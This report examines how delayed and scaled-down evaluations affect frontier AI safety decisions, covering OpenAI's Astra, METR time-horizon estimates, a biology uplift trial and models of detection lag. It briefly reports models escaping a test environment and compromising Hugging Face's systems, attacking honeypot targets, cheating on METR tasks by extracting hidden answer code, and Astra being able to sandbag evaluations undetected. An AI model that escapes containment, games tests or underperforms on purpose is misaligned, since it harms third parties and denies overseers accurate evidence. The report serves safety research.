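# How delayed and scaled-down evaluation results affect safety decisions for frontier AI

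## What safety evaluations are for and which decisions rest on them

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to inform a decision about its risks. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, test whether the models can help with biological weapons, break into computers or speed up AI research, and whether they tend to deceive people or exceed their instructions. If the results look dangerous, the company may add protections, limit who can use the model, postpone its release or stop working on it.

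An evaluation result can inform a safety decision only if it describes the model in question and reaches decision-makers before they decide. Results often meet neither condition. Training continues while testers work, so their results may describe an older version of the model, and tests are nearly always smaller in scale than the use they are meant to represent. How much these problems matter depends on the decision.

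### From checkpoint to release

Developers train a frontier model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Tests done before training ends are run on these checkpoints.

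The first decision is whether to continue training a model. OpenAI faced this decision with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessment, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) added that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

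Besides Astra, an incident in July gave reason for caution. OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold while staff ran smaller-scale training and evaluations. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

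The next decision is whether to deploy a model internally, meaning that its developer uses it before or without releasing it publicly. OpenAI counted internal deployment among its highest-risk workloads because an advanced model inside the company can have access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes what the company called a blocking alignment evaluation, added for Astra, which tests whether the model behaves as intended and must come before internal use. Anthropic also assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it internally.

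Developers usually decide whether to release a model, to whom, and in what form. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September but reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit security flaws, only to vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of its powerful capabilities.

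After release, a company can still withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers by switching it off or returning users to an older version. It cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them.

Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Outside evaluators supply evidence but have no vote. No law requires a developer to hire them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026); the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

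Most organisations that use frontier AI did not build it. A bank or government agency that puts another company's model into its own service has to decide whether to adopt the model, which data and tools to connect to it, when to move to a new version, and when to turn it off. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats these deployers as a separate group from developers, regulators and third-party evaluators. The distinction is useful because a deployer usually has to rely on the developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how the developer reached its results.

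Deployers also change the system that the developer tested when they add tools or build the model into a larger product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from an industry body, advises repeating safeguard tests after any such change. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, similarly advises government agencies that buy frontier systems to require recurring evaluations and to reassess after any material change in the model's performance.

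### The main kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the automated question set, or benchmark. A program gives every model the same questions and scores the answers, so results can be compared across models and over time. Agent tasks are more demanding, because the model gets tools and a goal, such as producing a working attack on a piece of software, and has to take many steps on its own. Both can run without a person watching, which makes them the easiest evaluations to repeat on each new checkpoint.

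In red-teaming, people (sometimes assisted by other models) act as adversaries and look for flaws that nobody has yet written a test for. Red-teaming is good at finding problems but not at measuring how common they are, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends following it with systematic measurement.

Trials with human participants measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. One group uses the model, while a control group uses, for example, only web search. The results depend heavily on the task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on completing the multistage work, so writing the protocol was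 apparently not the main difficulty.

All these methods can serve either of two purposes. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, ideally without safety training or filters and with serious effort spent on prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which evaluators call elicitation. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the finished product's protections hold. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These figures don't indicate how dangerous either model would be if someone stole it and removed the refusals.

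Alignment evaluations test what a model does unprompted. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation involved in the incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. In the tests that simulated the original benchmark environment, Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

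### How a score becomes an action

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before outside release. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. Safeguards must then apply during development too, and OpenAI's 2025 policy requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

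Neither definition contains a number, so somebody has to judge whether a set of test results amounts to the ability defined. Astra shows how much judgement that takes. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI also worried that the test's material had got into the training data. So it built a new set from 20 severe, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded from all these results that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after saying it could not rule that out.

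Thresholds also differ in when anyone can tell that a model has crossed them. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the harm or threshold crossing it warns of, while a lagging indicator changes only after the crossing. OpenAI uses both terms in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is a research agent of superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of that pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI will have produced about three generations of models before the lagging indicator is met.

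Every test has the same difficulty in milder form. Evaluation lag is the time between a model acquiring a property and decision-makers receiving a result that shows it. For Astra, the 25 days between suspicion and finding are only the part of the lag that outsiders can measure, since nobody outside OpenAI knows when during training the ability first appeared. A scaled-down test uses a smaller model, budget, sample, task or environment than the case it is used to judge. By that definition, almost every safety evaluation is scaled down. For example, OpenAI's evidence about "many" critical systems came from twenty flaws in one engine, plus one browser and one operating system.

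### The present model and the next one

Discussions of evaluations tend to conflate what the model being tested can do with what a later or larger model will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, separate the two questions because testers can interact with an existing model but have to infer a future model's abilities from models that exist now.

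For the model being tested, they hold that evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been prompted badly. Their best example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

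The Frontier Model Forum is more hopeful, and describes capability evaluations as helping to establish an upper bound. The disagreement is partly about how much certainty to demand. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test proves an ability absent, but a determined, well-equipped team that fails to find an ability has better evidence that it is absent than a hurried team does. They accept that thorough evaluation could in principle establish what human misusers can get out of a current model. They are least willing to accept this for a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that evaluators failed to elicit, or might deliberately underperform in the test. The second worry has since gained some support. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, in tests where the company pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not show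 that a model would do so for reasons of its own.

Forecasting needs further assumptions. Developers usually watch for precursor capabilities, lesser skills expected to appear before the dangerous one, and act when they appear. They leave a safety buffer between the score that triggers action and the level they consider dangerous. This works only if the precursors exist, testers can measure them, and the buffer is wide enough to leave time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it can fail. The gap may be narrower than expected, so that the dangerous capability arrives before the next scheduled test. Developers set rules on how often to test because of this risk. Or one improvement may produce the precursor and the dangerous capability at once, in which case testing more often does not help. Barnett and Thiergart add that such an improvement can come from a better algorithm or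 better supporting software, without any increase in computing power.

The argument is strongest against anyone who treats a clean evaluation result as a guarantee. It is weaker as a claim about how often precursors fail to appear, because it includes reasons why this could happen but no count of how often it has.

The decision to release a finished model depends mainly on what that model can do, while the decision to continue a training run depends on what the model will become, which no test of the current checkpoint can measure directly. In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether Astra as it stood was fit for release, and also whether to start the large RL run for future versions of Astra. Its evidence about the large run came from smaller runs. Decisions about internal use can depend on both current and future capabilities when staff are using a model that is still in training.

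### Two ways of being wrong

A decision based on an evaluation can be wrong in two ways. In a false reassurance, the developer goes ahead with a dangerous model because the result looked safe. In a false alarm, the developer delays or restricts a safe model because the result looked dangerous. False alarms have consequences too. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the use it monitors, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. A developer that applies safeguards before it is sure it needs them knowingly accepts such consequences.

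Delayed and scaled-down evaluations mostly make a model look safer than it is. Capabilities have tended to grow with further training and better tools, so an old result usually understates what the current model can do. Small tests also tend to understate capabilities, because cutting the time, tools or number of attempts gives the model fewer chances to succeed. A short test can easily miss rare misbehaviour that is likely to occur across millions of uses. Most of these limitations don't invalidate a positive finding (a zero-day found in a test of twenty flaws is still a zero-day). They mainly make negative findings less reliable, and those are the findings a developer needs in order to proceed.

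Evaluations can also exaggerate the danger. A scaled-down task can be easier than the real one, as writing a protocol is easier than laboratory work, and contaminated test questions inflate scores. Alignment may also improve from one version to the next, which, unlike a gain in capability, makes the new version less dangerous than older results suggest. For example, judging Astra by Sol's 56% on the honeypot tests would have raised a false alarm.

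## Why evaluation results arrive late

Before anyone can use an evaluation result, somebody has to design the test, get access to the model, run the test and grade the answers. If the testers work outside the company, its staff may also review their report and remove confidential material before publication. Several of these steps have documented durations, but they come from different models and tests, so adding them up would not give a typical total.

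### From test design to publication

Evaluators can design a test long before the model exists, but a strong enough model makes the test obsolete, and building a replacement delays the decision. This happened with Astra. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench covers browser flaws from June to August 2026, so the company presumably finished building it in August, shortly before it rated Astra Critical.

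Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models, five business days with Astra, and that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment but got only four. Under AEF-1, the standard on which SecureBio bases its practices, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Palisade Research's head of policy told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this was because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

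Governments may get earlier access to new models. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary framework, under which developers can offer the government a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Because 30 days is the maximum, the government could get less time.

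How long a test takes depends on what kind it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) estimates that comparing a new model with older ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days. Testing for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck to severe harm, such as laboratory technique, takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers get the model, and longer if early findings need investigation. By these estimates, four business days is enough time for benchmarks but barely enough for other tests.

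Multiple-choice benchmarks are quick to grade, but agent tasks can be hard to grade. METR (2026) had this problem when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to detect the cheating and then decide how to count it. Counting it as failure, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. More time for testing might have narrowed the interval, but it wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

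METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had shared sensitive information, so its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The review seems to have caused little delay in this case, since METR published on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced the model.

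Some delay at this stage is deliberate. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but it also means customers learn of the flaw later than the developer does.

Publishing an evaluation result can delay it by weeks. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart of time horizons on 8 May, 38 to 68 days later, depending on the date in March. METR could have told Anthropic the result much sooner, so this delay doesn't show when Anthropic learned it. The delay matters more to a bank or regulator whose only source is the chart, which also can't measure the strongest models reliably because its tasks are too short.

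### From months to days, and partly back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* noted that they sometimes had less than a week. People involved in the testing complained that it had become less thorough and lacked resources.

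More specifically, the critics complained that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which need custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, only on older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. They also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of finished models, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

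OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain why testing time fell from six months to a few days, because a program can quickly repeat what staff once did by hand, but it doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning. OpenAI's only response to that complaint was that no standard requires such tests and that it follows best practices and documents them. Its claim about checkpoints is hard to assess. In the same month, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that some developers were exploring automated ways to verify that a model had stayed within acceptable bounds since an earlier checkpoint, but that these techniques were not yet reliable.

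The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI called the testing before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet". At the government's request, it first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners, and it used this preview to test the safeguards further. Astra was broadly released 27 days after OpenAI first warned about Astra's cyber capabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time. The few days reported for o3 are therefore no longer a fair description of OpenAI's whole process. Little seems to have improved for outside testers, though, since SecureBio's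 time with Astra was about as short as the testing periods the Financial Times reported in 2025.

### A slow test: beginners in a laboratory

The laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS cited is a well-documented example of a slow evaluation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with the practical work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

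From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a stand-in virus and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

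The preregistered primary outcome was completing the middle three tasks. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.759). More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059).

With so few people finishing, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even some hindrance,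 but it makes a very large benefit unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, which normally makes an estimate less reliable, but it is probably still a better guide than the primary outcome, which is based on nine people.

A decision-maker who saw only the headline result would miss that the participants with LLMs also got further. They had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

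The available models changed even during the trial. Participants began with Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. They had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the final session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. The researchers warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

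### How far academic studies lag

Hong and colleagues at least started with the best models of the time. Most academic researchers don't, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), first posted in May. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to filter 112,303 candidates down to 18,574 that tested named LLMs on practical tasks, with medicine the largest named field. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each paper's gap is the ECI of the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their test, minus the ECI of the best model they tested.

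The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by 4.07 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text give the date of testing. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap falls to 3.83 points if they assume a year instead, and rises to 14.84 if they assume no interval, which in effect measures the gap on publication day. Among the 746 papers that state a date and have a usable score, the median is 3.52, though these are disproportionately medical papers. The gap is positive under every assumption, so we can safely conclude that academic studies usually test models behind the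 frontier, but not that the gap is 10.45 points.

Besides slow publication, another cause of the gap is that some researchers tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate how much of the gap comes from cost, access or delay. Most of these papers were not safety evaluations, but they matter to safety decisions because officials and deployers read them, often without being told which model the results describe. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

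Even a trial that tests the best model available can be out of date by the time it is published. Measured on the ECI, Hong and colleagues' trial would have had almost no gap at the start between the model it tested and the best one available. But Anthropic's models gained 11.72 points between Opus 4, which participants had in June 2025, and Opus 4.6, which was available when the paper came out. Gringras and Salahshoor treat 12 points as roughly one major generation. The ECI is a general index, so it doesn't measure how much better the newer models would have been at helping beginners in a laboratory.

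### Why speed and validity pull apart

Running only automated evaluations would be faster, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that they often don't provide full insight into a model's capabilities. It says expert red-teaming and human trials take longer but give better evidence of real-world risk. Much of the extra time is spent on the work the test is meant to measure. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to keep cells alive through three successive rounds of growth, and they needed time to fail and try again. Benchmarks of laboratory knowledge don't test this. Frontier models already outperformed experts on some of these benchmarks, yet only four of the 77 participants who had the models' help finished the core tasks.

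Some kinds of misbehaviour also take time to appear. In a paper of 13 November 2026, covered in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after the user gradually changes the context. More capable models may need even longer tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post from the same month, lists swarms of agents, long tasks and memory as sources of problems that are hard to bring out in a short period. Incidents in real use can take even longer to come to light.

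Making a slow test more conclusive tends to make it slower. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer trials, so that more participants have time to finish. But the models in a longer trial would have been even older by the time the results were published. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that such studies may not be feasible for every model. It proposes running them periodically to assess the overall level of risk, and using the results to work out what score on a quicker test should cause concern. This is a reasonable compromise, but it assumes that the relationship between scores on the quick test and real-world success stays the same for newer models, and confirming that would take another slow test.

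Some of the delay does not make a result more valid, though. About 34 weeks passed between the first session of Hong and colleagues' trial and the publication of their paper, and the participants were in the laboratory for only eight of them. Some of the other 26 weeks went to necessary work, including approval by an advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing. But a developer or government that wanted the answer sooner could have tried to shorten those 26 weeks without cutting any of the participants' sessions.

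## How far a model can move while results are pending

Those 26 weeks matter more the faster models improve. If a measure of capability doubles every T days, a result that is L days old understates the current level by a factor of 2^(L/T). A result one doubling time old, for example, is half the current level.

METR's time horizon is a convenient measure here because METR has estimated it in much the same way for many models. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the longest time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.1 by the time a result is 14 days old (2^(14/89)). The table repeats the calculation for longer lags and slower growth, counting four months as about 122 days and using METR's estimated doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

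| Age of the result | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 182 days | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

A 26-week (182-day) delay hides between a doubling and a quadrupling, while a two-week delay hides very little. Even on the fastest trend, cutting a two-week test to four days would only reduce the understatement from about 12% to about 3%, which is not worthwhile if the shorter test misses more.

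### Which doubling time to use

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon measure by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to models. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. In the January update, which used 228 tasks instead of 170, the doubling time was again about seven months for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

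The four-month figure falls between these estimates. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the update, gives four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together and three months for those from 2025 alone. Poleg, who charts METR's data, reports a later fit of about 129 days since 2023, using models up to April 2026.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's choice of tasks. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The update made the trend steeper by raising GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowering an early GPT-4 version's by 57%. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

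Individual measurements are uncertain too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that interval is 4.3 times the bottom, which matches the growth that the fastest trend predicts over half a year. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether a delay is serious, but not for correcting an old score.

The pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounts for a large share of computing budgets and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly. The post also says growth could instead accelerate if models start to speed up research inside AI companies. One reader commented that growth already looks slower after o3 when measured by the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, rather than 50%. Four months is therefore probably the better central estimate,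 while 89 days is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to be cautious about old results.

### What the factor describes

The formula describes the trend across frontier models. A finished model's weights don't change, so a 60-day-old result for GPT-5 still describes GPT-5, unless someone has since found better prompts or tools for it, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. The factor applies when somebody uses an old result to judge the newest model, as a bank or regulator might with METR's chart. It is also an average, because the frontier advances in steps, each time a developer finishes a better model. An old result may therefore still be accurate the day before a release and more out of date than the formula predicts the day after.

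Time horizon trends also don't measure how quickly danger is growing. METR's tasks mostly involve software and AI research, so a fourfold increase in time horizon doesn't mean models are four times as helpful to beginners in a laboratory, such as those in Hong and colleagues' trial. The trend can understate danger too. A model that progresses from two-hour to four-hour tasks may gain little that an attacker can use, or it may gain the one step that an attack still lacked.

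### How tests can miss a threshold

A threshold crossing can go unnoticed even when results are immediate, because the tests are too few or too weak. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the resulting lag in detection.

Bova and colleagues place danger on a single scale. An AI system's true level, y, rises as systems improve, and nobody observes it directly. Each test checks for one level of danger. If that level is above y, the test finds nothing, because the system lacks the ability being tested. If the level is at or below y, the test may detect the ability or miss it. They call the detection rate at each level the test sensitivity, r.

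The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detected danger. Since the model has no false positives, the estimate can't exceed the true level, and evaluators approach the truth only from below. For the estimate to be no higher than some level x, every test between x and y must have missed. The probability of that is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

If the sensitivity is k at every level, this becomes exp(−k(y − x)), so the chance of a large underestimate shrinks quickly as k rises. Away from the bottom of the scale, the estimate falls short of the truth by 1/k on average, which Bova and colleagues call the bias. Doubling the sensitivity therefore halves the bias.

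The same expression shows why evaluators notice a threshold late. If the threshold is at y*, the probability that they have detected the crossing is 1 − exp(−k(y − y*)). This probability is zero at the moment of crossing and rises only as the system moves further past the threshold. Two units past it, evaluators have a 63% chance of having noticed if k is 0.5, and a 98% chance if k is 2.

Bova and colleagues simulated danger on a scale from 0 to 10, rising by one unit per time step, with the threshold at 5. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive set detected the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the less sensitive set after 1.5. The less sensitive set had just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing. Values of 2 and 0.5 for k reproduce these results.

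They then cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The stronger set now missed the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set 40%. When they also moved the threshold up into the poorly tested range, both sets missed it more than 80% of the time. The quality of the easier tests hardly mattered in that case, because those tests gave no information about higher levels.

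The opposite arrangement, with most of the testing above level 6, also worked badly. If the hard tests were sensitive enough, evaluators usually detected the crossing eventually, but about one step later than with good tests throughout. They also greatly underestimated the danger as systems approached the threshold, so they would have had little warning. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and harder ones. They add that evaluators who start late have to spend more in less time and know less about where on the scale to test.

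In another simulation, competition between developers causes investment in new tests to collapse. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, but then systems outgrow them, and the shortfall jumps just after the threshold. A decision-maker would then have a bad estimate, even though past estimates had been good. Astra outgrew ExploitBench in a similar way, although in that case OpenAI noticed the problem because the score was perfect.

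The numbers in these simulations are illustrative, and a "step" is a unit of AI progress, not a number of months. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that r is difficult to infer from real evaluations and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real danger doesn't lie on one scale, and real tests produce false positives. Danger may also rise slowly at first and then steeply as general ability improves, in which case past estimates are a poor guide to where the next tests should aim.

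The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that easier tests are no less likely to work when harder ones have failed, so every additional test gives evaluators a fresh chance of detection. In practice, one mistake can weaken many tests at once. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, on the page where it records changes to its safety policy, that some of its 2024 evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the AI reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Running more tests with the same flaw would add much less than the formula suggests. The model also assumes that evaluators get each result immediately, so delays in running, grading and reporting real tests add to the lags it predicts.

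### Safety buffers and testing intervals

A developer can allow for both kinds of lag by acting before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. Anthropic (2023) did this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic committed to testing a model for signs of the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of training computation that older algorithms would have needed to produce an equally capable model. Anthropic proposed to track it through measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

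Anthropic also committed to testing every three months, regardless of how much effective compute had increased. This rule covers improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can make an existing model more capable without another large training run.

Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

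The safety buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern, so that training could continue during testing. In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger point at one test and is almost four times past it at the next. That leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for growth while the results are pending.

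Whether a buffer of 1.5 times is enough depends on the pace of progress. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the tests take 60 days, effective compute rises at that rate by a factor of about 1.4 before they finish, which is just inside the buffer.

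Now suppose the pace of progress doubles, which Anthropic's current policy treats as a possible sign of automated AI research. Growth is then 81-fold in a year and about 2.1-fold in 60 days. When the results arrive, the model is 8.2 times past the trigger point, and it crossed the dangerous level during testing. The testers kept to their schedule, but the buffer was too small for the faster pace.

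Testing more often would help, as would pausing training during the tests. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher levels might need a test each time effective compute doubles. With that interval, the model in the example would be only 4.1 times past the trigger point. But effective compute can grow much faster within a single training run than the yearly average implies, so a developer should calculate the margin from the actual run's schedule.

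### What happened to the numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It said the extra days had allowed better elicitation. To avoid rushed tests, it extended the interval to six months but kept the fourfold trigger for effective compute. The three-day delay made almost no difference, but the longer interval matters more. On METR's 89-day doubling trend, the time horizon of frontier models grows by a factor of 2.0 in three months and 4.1 in six. On the seven-month trend, the factors are 1.4 and 1.9.

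More seriously, Anthropic admitted in the same review that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide the sixfold buffer. It said that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

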